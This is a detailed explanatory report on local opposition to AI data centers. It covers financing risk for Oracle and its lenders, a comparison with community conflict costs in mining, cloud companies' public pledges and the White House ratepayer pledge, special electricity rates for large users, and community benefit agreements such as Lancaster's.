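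Oracle's earlier troubles also suggest that its finances matter more than local opposition. Its shares fell in December 2025 when talks over funding the Michigan project stalled, which Semafor attributed to the backer's concerns about Oracle's debt and AI spending. Parameter's *Oracle (ORCL) stock pressured as rising borrowing costs and zoning delays* describes a project with the same $16 billion price and partner, Blackstone, as the Michigan project. There, a zoning refusal delayed the deal while lenders pressed Oracle for stricter leases. Spreads on similar Oracle-backed projects widened between September and January to levels typical of borrowers below investment grade. Saline Township refused the rezoning in September but relented within weeks, so the refusal can't explain four months of rising costs across several projects.

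Oracle has the lowest credit rating of the large cloud companies, and its shares had fallen 30% during 2026 by the time of the notice, so a refused pipeline gives its lenders another reason to worry. No similar effect is visible for Microsoft, Google, Amazon or Meta, whose spending has kept rising. Interest rates on hardware loans show a similar divide. The rate on Fermi's most expensive loan is nearly ten percentage points higher than the rate on the loan backed by Meta's contract, and Cape Fear Advisors attributes the difference to who backs the equipment.

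Peck adds that the notice might even reassure some investors, because bondholders of the cloud companies are safer if the companies can delay payments on unfinished buildings. The risk then moves to whoever financed the building, in this case Blue Owl and the banks.

Banks also have reason to want less of that risk. The loans are very large and depend on a handful of tenants, so a few disrupted projects could matter to a single lender, especially during construction (EMARKETER's *AI data centers prove a catch-22 for banks*). Some banks have looked for investors to take on part of the possible losses. The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks* reports that Frank Benhamou, a fund manager at Cheyne Capital, considers these deals riskier than typical risk-sharing deals, partly because construction projects can fail. The article describes political resistance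 as an additional risk, not the main one.

In November, an unnamed seller offered about a dozen data center loans worth $500 million, and one slice appears to come from Jupiter (Ehsan 2026, *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million*). The sale price would be better evidence than private quotes of how much of a discount buyers want. The offer alone is weak evidence that the loans are in trouble, since banks also sell sound loans to make room for new ones.

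### The precedent from mining

Researchers have measured the cost of conflict with communities more carefully in mining than in any other industry. Franks, Davis and colleagues (2014), in *Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs*, interviewed 45 people in confidence, mostly finance, legal and sustainability staff at mining, oil and gas companies. They also analyzed 50 mining projects around the world that had long or escalating disputes.

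Delay came up more often than any other cost. Several interviewees reported that a mine costing $3 billion to $5 billion to build loses roughly $20 million for every week that a conflict holds up production. The figure is in net present value, which counts money received later as worth less. Franks and colleagues checked it against the public accounts of a Latin American mine, where a nine-month delay during construction in 2010 added $750 million to the cost, or about $19 million a week.

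Over a year, $20 million a week comes to about $1 billion, or 21% to 35% of what the mine cost to build. The interest and rent at Jupiter come to about 7% of the money invested. Most of the difference is probably because the mining figure measures lost production, while the Jupiter figure counts only the cost of tying up money. If a delayed data center lost the same proportion as the mine, a year's delay at Jupiter would cost $4 billion to $7 billion.

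The study also covers costs that delay calculations leave out. Interviewees said the one companies most often overlooked was senior managers' time. One company assumed that its managers would spend 5% of their time on disputes with local people and others affected by a project. In one country in the Asia-Pacific region, it found the share was 35% to 50%. In Peru, design changes that Anglo American made to its Quellaveco mine after protests about water raised the estimated cost from $3.3 billion to $5 billion. Another company reviewed a dozen of its projects, scaled up the results, and attributed more than $6 billion in costs over two years to "nontechnical risks", which include permit delays and politics as well as local conflict.

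Investors in that industry sometimes account for opposition when they value companies. Vedanta's shares fell by around 10% in 2010 after the Indian government, responding to protests, revoked the permits for a bauxite mine that was to supply the company's $1 billion refinery. The bank Credit Suisse cut its valuation of the Australian company AGL Energy by 2.9% to allow for delays to a contested gas project. Peru's banking regulator treated social conflict as a credit risk for the country's banks. Oracle's 4% fall looks like a milder version of what happened to Vedanta.

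The comparison has several weak points, and not all of them make the mining figures too high for data centers.

The 50 cases were chosen because they were serious conflicts, so they cost much more than an average dispute. Half involved a blockade, 21 involved at least one death, and 15 ended with the suspension and abandonment of the project. Data center opponents in the United States have mostly relied on hearings, lawsuits and ballots, and they rarely interrupt a site that is already running. The study's stoppages at working mines, one of which cost $100 million a year, have no real equivalent at U.S. data centers so far.

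Many of the amounts also come from anonymous company staff, some of whom would have more important jobs if their employers took conflict more seriously. Three of the researchers had done paid work for mining and oil companies, governments and civil society organizations. A Ford Foundation grant paid for part of the study, and some companies helped with fieldwork transport and logistics.

The largest difference between a mine and a data center is that ore can't move. A mining company that loses a site loses the deposit, and the developers of one Argentine project wrote off $379 million. A cloud company can serve its customers from another building if it has one. But chips bought for a stalled data center become outdated, while gold left in the ground is still there when the protests end. A delay therefore costs a data center less than a mine if it comes early, but may cost it more if it comes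 after the chips arrive.

Franks and colleagues found that projects were most likely to be suspended or abandoned when conflict came during feasibility studies and construction, before the company had made its full investment and begun earning revenue. Companies tended to withdraw or redesign when conflict came early, and to adapt the design or pay for social programs when it came late. Microsoft's exit from Caledonia and Project Blue's switch to air cooling fit this pattern. The researchers also warn that a company that learns to calculate the cost of conflict may just budget for it. At least one had already added a 50% margin to its construction costs for delays caused by communities.

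### What companies and investors have disclosed

In October 2025, three weeks after it left Caledonia, Microsoft told investors in its quarterly filing that operational risks including "community opposition, local moratoriums and hyper-local dissent" could impede or delay its building plans, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Warns Investors About Local Opposition to Data Centers* (2025).

Microsoft's warning shows that a company with very good information considered local opposition worth mentioning before most polls had turned against data centers. It is less useful for judging the size of the risk, because American companies have to disclose significant risks, and a broadly worded warning is easy to include and offers some protection if shareholders later sue. Microsoft gave no estimate of the delay or the cost. It was spending almost $35 billion a quarter on data centers and other capital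 projects at the time, and $45.2 billion a year later.

Oracle's force majeure notice is stronger evidence because issuing it had a downside for the company. The investment bank RBC Capital Markets took the notice as a sign that Oracle now saw enough risk to want legal protection. Oracle continued to describe the project as on schedule. In October, its executives gave a construction update during a tour of the site, while yet another permit proceeding was delayed (Searchlight New Mexico's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026)).

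Public opposition to data centers has changed how most lenders work more than how much they lend. By August 2026, it had not slowed the big banks that finance data centers, such as JPMorganChase and Goldman Sachs, though they were reconsidering how they manage the risk (Crosman (2026), in *How banks are navigating the AI data center backlash*). New York's moratorium also had little effect on them. It stops new projects but doesn't affect the loans and bonds already financing construction (Pape (2026), in *New York's data center freeze misses the credit markets*). A moratorium may even help the owners of existing data centers by keeping competitors out while demand exceeds supply.

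Institutional investors, such as pension funds, had also been willing backers. *What Does Growing NIMBY-ism Mean for Data Center Investing?*, a September 2026 article in the trade publication Chief Investment Officer, concluded that state and local bans had not yet meaningfully affected new construction. Consultants still considered the investment trend strong but were advising caution and diversification. The article appeared before the November ballot measures and before trackers had published their totals for the third quarter, when cancellations rose sharply.

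Much of the money at risk is hard for investors to see. Doug Colandrea of Kroll Bond Rating Agency told Chief Investment Officer that the sums are now too large for companies' own balance sheets, so more of the financing sits elsewhere. Semafor reported that cloud companies, including Oracle, Microsoft and Meta, had together committed to about $500 billion of data center leases by December 2025. A pension fund could own shares in a data center's tenant, a stake in the landlord's fund and part of the loan, so one refused permit could affect all three.

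### Reputation, and the case of Memphis

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that the industry would quickly lose the "social permission" to use scarce energy for AI unless the results improved things like health, education and the work of governments. A cloud provider could be generous to every town it builds in and still lose that permission if the public sees little benefit from AI or if another company behaves badly.

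xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, has tested how much a bad local reputation costs. In 2024 it turned a former appliance factory in southwest Memphis, Tennessee, into a data center called Colossus within a few months. The grid couldn't supply enough power that quickly, so xAI ran gas turbines on the site without air permits, on the argument that temporary equipment didn't need them. The nearest neighborhoods are mostly Black and had lived with industrial pollution for decades. In the spring of 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents, counted 35 turbines. In June the civil rights organization NAACP gave notice that it intended to sue under the Clean Air Act, and in July the county health department issued a permit for 15.

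A commercial penalty for xAI is hard to find. In the same month as the permit, the US Department of Defense awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million. xAI went on to build Colossus 2, now the second-largest AI data center in operation. Lenders don't seem to have penalized it for Memphis either. In 2026, SpaceX closed a deal to lease up to $51.3 billion of AI chips at 8.28%, a rate that Cape Fear Advisors attributes to SpaceX's own credit.

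In New Mexico, Oracle and its partners applied for permits, and opponents used each application to slow the project. xAI started its computers first and argued about permits afterward, when opponents could no longer delay it. It also moved into an existing factory, which probably spared it a rezoning fight. Oracle, which sought permits first, has so far done worse financially. Few other companies could copy xAI's approach, since most hyperscale sites need new buildings and money from outside lenders, who want to see the permits.

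Other companies may bear part of the cost of the dispute in Memphis and others like it. PYMNTS's *Grassroots Backlash Forces Big Tech to Rewrite Data Center Playbook* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that supplies power to Memphis and most of the state, voted to create a separate, higher electricity rate for data centers. It links the vote to public pressure across the country, not to xAI in particular. A special rate for data centers applies whether or not a company consulted its neighbors. The large cloud companies have also begun offering communities hundreds of millions of dollars in benefits, partly because of their shared reputation.

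### Has hostility cost anyone customers?

There is little sign that a cloud company has lost customers because people objected to one of its data centers. Meta's daily users kept growing through 2026, and Microsoft still had more demand for computing than it could meet. Businesses that rent cloud computing rarely know which building their software runs in, and data center vacancy of 1.4% in the main American markets leaves them few alternatives. If supply catches up with demand, customers embarrassed by a provider's reputation will find it easier to leave.

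Small local businesses are more exposed to lost trust than cloud companies. In Franklin County, Missouri, residents called for a boycott of the Bank of Washington after the family of its chief executive sold a farm for a data center, and protesters picketed the bank's headquarters on May 1, 2026 (Place (2026), in *Missouri bank faces call for boycott over data-center controversy*). Unlike a cloud provider's customers, a local bank's customers can switch in an afternoon and know who owns the business.

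Developers face a different risk because each one depends on a few very large tenants. When Amazon apparently withdrew from Project Blue over the new cooling design, it gave up one site among many, but Beale had to continue a multibillion-dollar campus without the customer it had planned it around.

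## What have the cloud companies promised the public?

On January 13, 2026, three months after dropping its plans in Caledonia, Microsoft published five promises to the American communities where it builds, owns and operates data centers. Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) argued that asking the public to pay more for electricity because of AI was "both unfair and politically unrealistic" when technology companies are so profitable. OpenAI and Anthropic made similar promises within a month, and in March seven companies signed a joint pledge at the White House. These promises were made to the public at large, unlike a community benefit agreement, which is a contract with one community.

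### Microsoft's five commitments

Microsoft has promised to ask utilities and state commissions to set its electricity rates high enough to cover the full cost of serving its data centers, and to keep paying for the transmission lines and substations they need. This is a real concession, since few companies ask a regulator to charge them more, but the commissions still decide the rates. Microsoft also promised to tell utilities early how much power it expects to need. In the wholesale market that covers much of the Midwest, it had already contracted for 7.9 GW of new generation, more than double its consumption.

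The plan's clearest number is its water target. Microsoft aims to improve water-use intensity, roughly the water its data centers use per unit of computing, by 40% by 2030. Its total water use would still rise if its computing grew by more than two-thirds in that time, which it probably will given how fast the company is building. Microsoft also promised to return more water than it withdraws, in the same water districts, through work such as repairing leaks in city pipes and restoring wetlands. It will publish its water use for each region where it has data centers. This partly addresses the complaint about secrecy, although neighbors can't learn from a regional total how much water one building uses.

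Microsoft's promise on jobs has no hiring target. The company will pay for training and has signed an agreement with North America's Building Trades Unions, a federation of construction unions, to find and train skilled workers near its sites. By Microsoft's own figures, few jobs remain after construction. More than 1,300 people were building its data centers in Washington state, and it expected a little over 650 employees and contractors to work in the finished ones there by the end of 2027. Microsoft has more than 20 data centers around the town of Quincy alone, so the average would be at most about 30 workers per data center.

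Microsoft has promised not to ask local governments to lower their property tax rates for its data centers. It cites Quincy, where it has been building since 2008. The county's property tax revenue rose from about $60 million to more than $180 million over two decades, and the town's poverty rate fell from 29.4% in 2013 to 13.1% in 2023. Data centers can't account for all of these changes, but the rise in tax revenue is hard to dispute. The commitment doesn't cover state sales tax exemptions, which can be worth a great deal to a company that keeps buying new chips.

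The last commitment is free AI training through schools, libraries and chambers of commerce, along with support for local nonprofits. Microsoft already matches its employees' donations and volunteer hours, up to $15,000 per employee each year. These programs do little about water, noise or secrecy, which come up far more often at hearings.

The words "build, own, and operate" limit the whole plan to Microsoft's own data centers. Cloud companies also rent many data centers from developers, so people who live next to one that Microsoft leases can't assume the promises apply there. In April, Microsoft's *Building AI infrastructure the Community-First way in Canada* (2026) extended the approach to Canada.

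### How the other companies compare

| Company | Date in 2026 | Promise on electricity | Measurable target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | January 13 | Ask regulators for rates that cover its full costs | 40% better water-use intensity by 2030 |
| OpenAI | January 20 | Pay its own way, with a separate plan for each Stargate site | None across all sites |
| Anthropic | February 11 | Pay for grid upgrades and cover price increases that its demand causes | 100% of the upgrades needed to connect its data centers |
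| Amazon | March 4 | Pay its full costs, including new generation and grid upgrades | Return more water than it uses by 2030 |
| Google | March 4 | The White House pledge | None in the pledge |
| Meta | March 4 | Pay the full cost of the energy it uses | Restore more water than it uses by 2030 |

Anthropic's promise is the broadest. A data center can raise other people's bills because the utility has to build lines and substations for it, or because its demand pushes up the market price of power. Most of the pledges address the lines and substations directly and rely on new power plants to deal with the market price. Anthropic also promised that, until enough new generation is running, it will work with outside experts to estimate how much its demand has raised prices and will cover the increase. Its commitments apply fully only where it develops a data center with partners for its own use.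 Where it leases space in existing data centers, it is still "exploring further ways" to deal with the effect on prices. That exception could be large, because AI companies rent much of their computing.

OpenAI depends even more on its partners. OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (2026) said that in Wisconsin the developers would underwrite all of the power infrastructure through a special electricity rate, and that OpenAI's partners would spend at least $175 million there on local infrastructure and water restoration. It also said the Saline Township project in Michigan would pay for new battery storage. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) noted at the time that many details of OpenAI's and Microsoft's plans were unclear.

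Amazon's water goal is easier to check than it was a year ago. The company disclosed for the first time that its data centers used 2.5 billion gallons worldwide in 2025, Latitude Media reported, while Google, Meta and Microsoft had published totals since at least 2020. Amazon says it returned three gallons for every four it used that year, while Latitude Media puts the share at two-thirds. Amazon's current projects should eventually return 5.8 billion gallons a year, so it could meet the goal even if its water use doubled. But the goal is companywide, and repairing a pipe in one state does nothing for a well in another, so Microsoft's promise to return water to the same districts matters more to neighbors.

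In August, Meta (2026) announced a $1 billion fund for teachers, first responders, and energy and water infrastructure in places where it has data centers. The fund is less than 1% of what the company expects to spend on capital projects this year. The Next Web's *Meta is giving $1bn to data centre towns* contrasts the fund with Meta's energy supply, which includes ten gas plants for Hyperion and a 200 MW gas plant in Ohio. Meta's withdrawal from RE100, a group of businesses committed to renewable electricity, became public in July. Building its own gas plants may well help Meta keep its promise about bills, but it also gives neighbors air pollution to object to. Similar objections have delayed Oracle's campus in New Mexico.

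### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

President Trump introduced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge on February 24, 2026, during his State of the Union address. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it on March 4. Anthropic was not among the seven, though its own promise resembled a draft that the White House had been discussing with technology companies, as Plautz (2026), in *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs*, reported. According to White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the companies agree to:

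- build, bring or buy enough new power to meet their new demand, and pay its full cost;
- pay for all the grid upgrades their data centers need;
- negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay them whether or not they use the power;
- hire and train people in the places where they build;
- work with grid operators and, whenever possible, lend their backup generators during shortages.

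The third promise would protect ratepayers most if a data center closed early, because the utility would still collect the money. It is also the one companies can't keep on their own, since a utility and a state commission have to agree to the rate.

The pledge isn't legally binding. It has no deadline, reporting requirement or penalty, and the companies will "voluntarily negotiate" their rates. The law firm Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* describes it as "industry self-commitment rather than new statutory mandates". Trump's accompanying proclamation, the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), is more emphatic, stating that the companies "guarantee" that their energy needs won't raise household electricity costs. A household whose bill went up anyway would have trouble showing which company caused the increase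 or collecting on the guarantee.

Some signers made further promises. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said xAI would develop 1.2 GW of power as the main supply for its supercomputer and do the same for every additional data center, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026). xAI had run gas turbines without permits in Memphis, so its promise to generate more of its own power was unlikely to reassure everyone there.

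On July 23, Trump extended the pledge to states, utilities and developers. Adding developers closed an obvious gap. Boak and Daly (2026) reported in *Trump promises cheaper power from data centers* that by then 23 governors, all Republicans, had signed, along with at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities and 27 data center developers. Democratic governors said the White House had not contacted them, according to Guillén (2026) in *Trump expands data center power price pledge*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026) announced that the pledge now covered 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. That figure reflects the size of the signers and doesn't mean that 80% of households have any new legal protection.

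The bill that would have put parts of the pledge into law was also weak. It would have required states to start considering within a year whether large customers should pay for the grid upgrades they cause, and to finish within two years, but states could have decided against it. The House passed the bill 417–3. On September 30, a Senate motion to take it up failed 57–43, three votes short of the 60 needed, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called the bill "toothless" and wanted a mandatory rule. The Republican leader, John Thune, accused Democrats of denying his party a win before the midterms.

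The bill's failure may not have mattered much. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" a change already under way in the states (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

### How a special electricity rate works

That change is the spread of large-load tariffs, which are special rates for very large users. A utility proposes the terms, consumer groups and companies argue over them before the state commission, and the commission approves, changes or rejects them. Once the commission approves a rate, the utility must charge it and the customer must pay it. The rate then gives a promise to "pay our own way" a definite meaning, and the regulator can enforce it.

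An ordinary rate puts other customers at risk because the utility spends money before it knows how much power the data center will use. Suppose a data center reserves 500 MW for 15 years, and the utility needs $90 million a year from it to pay for the plants and lines. These numbers are invented, but such rates contain terms like these. The utility bills fuel separately and charges $15 a month for each kilowatt, which brings in exactly $90 million a year if the data center uses everything it reserved.

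Under the special rate, the customer has to pay for at least 80% of the power it reserved, which is $72 million a year. If it leaves early, it owes an exit fee equal to five years of minimum payments, or $360 million.

| What the data center does | Pays under an ordinary rate | Pays under the special rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all 500 MW | $90 million a year | $90 million a year |
| Uses only 200 MW | $36 million a year | $72 million a year |
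| Closes after five years | Nothing more | $360 million once |

If the data center used only 200 MW, the ordinary rate would leave the utility $54 million short every year, which it would try to recover from its other customers. The special rate cuts the shortfall to $18 million. If the data center closed after five years, the utility would still need $900 million over the remaining ten. The exit fee would cover 40% of that, and other customers could have to pay the rest unless the utility sold the capacity to someone else. Who pays under a special rate therefore depends on the minimum, the length of the contract and the size of the fee, and the parties fight over these terms before the commission.

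An exit fee is also useful only if the company that owes it can pay. A developer may set up a separate company for each site, with few assets besides the building, so utilities ask for collateral or a guarantee from a richer parent company. Amazon says its utility agreements include minimum charges, financial guarantees and multiyear commitments. It has taken part in rate cases in Indiana, Missouri, Ohio, Oregon and Virginia.

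In Wisconsin, Microsoft backed a rate for "Very Large Customers" that would charge data centers the cost of the electricity needed to serve them. OpenAI's partners in the state planned to use a special rate from the same utility group, WEC, which serves their site. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis signed a law in May that he said would stop utilities from passing data centers' energy costs on to households and small businesses. Boak and Daly counted dozens of state legislatures and utility commissions that had moved to make data centers pay for their power, including new plants and lines.

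Special rates don't fully protect other customers, though. In the PJM region, a data center's demand raises the price that every customer pays for generating capacity, so its neighbors' bills go up even if it pays its own share in full. The evidence of higher bills is strongest for this problem, and the pledges have done the least to fix it. To address the problem, the White House agreed with Mid-Atlantic governors in January on principles that included more than $15 billion of new power plants, a cap on payments to existing ones, and a requirement that data centers pay for the generation built for them. In July, it complained that PJM had still not carried out the principles.

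### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies and their allies also tried to persuade the public and its representatives. Trade groups for technology companies and electric utilities endorsed the pledge in March. At the July event, Trump told executives and governors, "You have to convince your community." In August, Amazon and Meta publicly supported Governor Abbott's standards for data centers in Texas.

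The industry was less enthusiastic about turning the promises into law. *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* (Davidson, 2026) reported that data center companies objected to late changes to the ratepayer bill's text when a House committee unanimously approved it in July. In California, the industry opposed a bill meant to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer for the Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, said that the companies signing the pledge were "simultaneously opposing efforts at the state level" to make them keep it. A company might have good reasons to oppose a particular bill, such as one that charged it for costs it didn't cause, but the industry's opposition weakens the claim that a voluntary pledge is just a quicker way to get the same result as a law.

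The industry gained little from its campaign spending. The Leading the Future network spent millions on the midterms, but Senator Jon Husted lost his seat in Ohio, where the network's affiliate had focused. Husted had also led the Senate effort to pass the ratepayer bill, which stalled five weeks before the election.

### What the companies have kept so far

The best evidence that companies are covering their costs comes from agreements with utilities. In Indiana, regulators approved a deal between Amazon and the utility NIPSCO that Amazon expects to save NIPSCO's customers about $1 billion over 15 years. Indiana Michigan Power, another utility in the state, announced lower rates shortly before the March signing, and Amazon attributed the reduction partly to revenue from data centers. In Louisiana, Meta will pay for seven more gas plants and three large batteries under a revised agreement.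 Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* put the expected savings for the utility's customers at over $2 billion, up from an earlier $650 million.

These are forecasts, from a company and from the state agency that recruited Meta, and some of the agreements were in place before anyone signed the pledge. The forecasts are plausible, since a large customer that pays its share of fixed costs leaves less for others to pay. But the first filing under Indiana's "80/20" law protected ratepayers much less than its backers had promised, so a good deal at one utility doesn't guarantee one elsewhere. The consulting firm ICF estimates that growing demand for electricity could raise monthly bills by 15% to 40% by 2030. If that happens, companies will be able to say they paid for everything they promised to, and most customers won't be able to tell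 whether that's true.

It is too early to judge most of the other promises. The water targets run to 2030, and many of the promised power plants don't exist yet. Microsoft set the nearest deadline, saying in January that it wanted to put its commitments into practice in the first half of 2026, but it defined few of them precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether it met that goal.

Critics object most to the lack of enforcement. Environmental groups and others told POLITICO that the White House pledge was closer to a photo opportunity than a protection. A resident whose bill rises has no contract with Microsoft or Google and almost certainly couldn't sue over a blog post or a pledge made to the president. Supporters of the voluntary approach, such as the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, say companies need flexibility to choose between building power generation, paying for upgrades and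 negotiating a rate. That is a fair argument about how companies should pay, but it doesn't address residents' question about who checks that they have paid.

Residents have more power in a rate case, where a consumer group can ask for the utility's cost figures and quote the cloud company's pledge if the company argues for a lower minimum payment. But the group has to take part while the commission is still setting the terms, which may be months after the zoning fight ends.

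## What is a community benefit agreement, and what do the signed ones contain?

A community benefit agreement (CBA) is a contract in which a developer promises a community money, services or limits on a project. In exchange, the community usually agrees to support the project or stop fighting it. For example, it might write to the permitting agency in support or promise not to file a lawsuit, according to Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026). Unlike the pledges that cloud companies made in 2026, a CBA gives at least those who signed it the right to sue.

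The community benefit agreement dates from 2001, when a coalition of neighborhood groups and unions in Los Angeles signed a contract with the developer of an entertainment district next to the Staples Center arena. The developer promised money for parks, local hiring and affordable housing, and the coalition supported the project. Communities have since signed similar contracts over mines, factories and power plants. Byron, New York, a town of fewer than 3,000 people, negotiated almost $25 million over 20 years from a 280 MW solar farm, or about $89,000 per megawatt.

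### Who signs, and who can sue

World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* calls a community benefit agreement private when a coalition of residents, unions and local organizations signs it, and public when a city or county does. Private agreements are still rare for data centers.

A coalition that signs a community benefit agreement can sue if the developer breaks a promise. But it may not be able to afford the lawyers and engineers it needs, outsiders can't always tell whom it represents, and the contract often stays secret. A government can withhold a rezoning or a water connection until the developer agrees to terms, and public records laws generally apply to what it signs. But officials decide whether to enforce the contract, so a resident who thinks the developer is breaking it usually has to persuade them to act.

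State law can also limit local governments' use of CBAs. Tennessee doesn't let them require a CBA as a condition of state incentives or tax breaks, and Texas doesn't let them require or enforce one. In those states, residents may have to negotiate with the developer themselves.

A CBA is binding whenever the parties sign it, but the Federation of American Scientists advises communities to negotiate before the developer has its approvals. After a rezoning, a town has little left to offer the developer unless the project needs further votes.

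When Middlesex Township, Pennsylvania, drew up an agreement in August 2026, the developer of a 694-acre project there offered $14 million even though it already had approval for the first phase and had begun substantial construction. The developer had reasons to want the township's goodwill, because the township hadn't finished deciding on the later phases and opponents had challenged the rezoning, several approvals and the state permits.

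The lawsuits also affect when the township gets the money. Under Middlesex Township's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2026), the developer pays in six installments as construction starts and buildings open. While any legal challenge is pending, the developer's own lawyers hold the installments in an account for the township, which can't spend them. Residents who sue over the rezoning therefore delay money that their neighbors may be counting on for parks, police or lower taxes.

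### Deals that resemble a CBA

A development agreement is a contract between a local government and a developer that sets the terms of a project, such as which zoning rules apply and who builds the roads and pipes. It can include community benefits, but they aren't its main purpose. In practice, development agreements and community benefit agreements overlap, and most data center contracts with community benefits aren't titled "community benefit agreement."

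A payment in lieu of taxes, or PILOT, replaces a tax from which the government has exempted the developer. It is usually smaller than the tax, so it shouldn't count as an extra benefit. In Warrenton, Missouri, the developer will pay most local taxing bodies 25% of what it would otherwise have owed on its equipment. Middlesex Township's agreement also has a PILOT clause. If the township uses the money to cut its property tax rate, the developer makes up the tax lost on its own land, but it can subtract that amount from the $14 million, so the clause costs it nothing extra.

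An ordinance is a law that applies to every project of a certain kind, so residents don't have to negotiate each time. Detroit's ordinance sets out when and how developers must negotiate community benefits. Memphis passed one in 2025 that reserves 25% of the property taxes from AI data centers for public projects within five miles of them. The money comes from taxes the companies already owe, so the rule doesn't raise their tax bill. The Federation of American Scientists' *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* adds that an ordinance goes through a public comment period, while a city can negotiate a contract with less public input.

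States can set conditions too. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania issued an order tying certain state tax incentives to what data centers disclose about energy costs, community engagement, jobs and the environment. Amazon agreed in December 2026 to meet his requirements at its projects in three northeastern counties (Jad 2026, *Developers, including Amazon, are aligning with Shapiro's data center requirements*).

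A gift gives the community no rights. Compass, the developer that gave up on the Digital Gateway, paid $15 million for an animal shelter in Ellis County, Texas, and OpenAI, Oracle and other companies donated $10 million for a recreation center in the city of Saline, Michigan (Hoplamazian (2026), in *Want an Animal Shelter?*). The $14 million in neighboring Saline Township, by contrast, was part of a settlement that a court can enforce.

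### Lancaster, clause by clause

Lancaster, Pennsylvania, has the best-known data center CBA and, as far as Columbia Law School and the World Resources Institute know, the first. The developer, Chirisa Technology Parks, plans three buildings on two campuses of about 75 acres each, both former printing plants. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, will lease the first building and has committed up to $6 billion to it. The city council voted on the agreement on November 20, 2025, according to WHP 580's *Lancaster Council Votes on Data Center Agreement* (2025). The terms below come from City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025), the draft that the city published that month. The parties are the city and three companies that own the sites, but not CoreWeave.

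The owners will pay $20 million, half to a community foundation for economic development and half to a city fund for sustainability and clean energy. They pay in installments of $2.5 million, some when a building gets its construction loan and some when it opens. The first $250,000 was due within 30 days of signing, to pay for a plan for spending the rest. Columbia Law School puts the total at $20.25 million by adding that sum, but the draft includes it in the $20 million.

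All of the $20 million depends on the two buildings on the East campus. The West campus building adds nothing to the payment, though at about a million square feet it is nearly as large as the other two combined. Half of the money depends on the second East building, which faces a zoning appeal. Baxtel's *CoreWeave* reports that a judge put the hearing on hold in September 2026, and that the first building should be finished in the summer of 2027. An owner owes almost nothing until it has final approvals that are not under appeal and has closed on a construction loan, so an appeal can delay Lancaster's money.

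A six-member committee decides how the foundation spends its $10 million. Two members represent the owners. Columbia Law School points out that none directly represents residents.

**Water.** Each campus can use up to 20,000 gallons of city water a day and must have closed-loop cooling. The previous user averaged 100,000 to 125,000 gallons a day, according to the City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*. The developer probably gave up nothing by accepting the cap. Two months earlier, it had told the regional water regulator that each site would use less than 20,000 gallons a day on average, and using more would have needed the regulator's approval (WITF's *Data centers’ water allotment to be 80% less than former printing plants* (2025)). The cap is still useful because the city can enforce it for 20 years, and a later tenant might want a different cooling system.

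**Noise.** Before construction, engineers measure the background noise at the nearest homes during the quietest hour of the day and of the night, and at nearby parks during the quietest hour of the day. Noise from the campus may not exceed those levels at those places. This limit is strict, because a source as loud as the background raises the total by about 3 decibels, which most people barely notice. The owners must also enclose the backup generators and may test them only in the daytime and never on Sundays or federal holidays.

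The limit is harder to check. The owners test noise once, when a campus is complete. After that, the city can ask for another test only in response to a complaint it considers reasonable, and only once every two years. If a fan starts to whine a month after a test, neighbors could wait almost two years for the next one.

**Clean energy.** All of the electricity must be "derived from clean energy sources", which include nuclear power. The data center's owner can meet the requirement by buying renewable energy certificates from anywhere in the United States. A certificate is proof that someone generated a certain amount of renewable electricity, and its holder can sell it separately from the power. A data center in Pennsylvania could therefore run on ordinary grid power and buy certificates from a wind farm in Texas.

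A ten-year contract satisfies the requirement for the full 20 years. An owner whose ten-year contract covers less than 100% can pay the city once and owe nothing more:

| Clean share in the contract | Payment for an East building | Payment for the West building |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| At least 80% | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| At least 60% | $5 million | $10 million |
| Less than 60% | No buyout: must reach 100% every year | No buyout: must reach 100% every year |

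The most CoreWeave's landlord could pay for the first building is less than 0.1% of CoreWeave's $6 billion commitment, so the payments are unlikely to influence anyone's choice of power. The security for them also looks too small. If all three buildings reached only 60%, the owners would owe $20 million, but the letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay if the customer doesn't) behind this clause is for $10 million.

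The agreement lasts 20 years, and a buyer of either site has to take on its obligations. If an owner misses one of the payments, which total $20 million, the city can draw on a separate letter of credit for the full amount without first winning a lawsuit. The draft lets the city accept a guarantee from a company worth at least $100 million in place of the letter of credit.

Promises about noise, water and energy are harder to enforce. The owner gets 30 days to fix a problem, or 60 if it has started the work. The city can then ask a court to order compliance. In its summary, the city describes an order to stop operating as the strongest remedy available. But the draft sets no fines for breaking the noise or water limits, and a judge may be reluctant to shut down a multibillion-dollar data center for exceeding the noise limit by a few decibels. An owner's liability for other breaches is limited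 to its stake in the property, and only the city and the owners can enforce the agreement.

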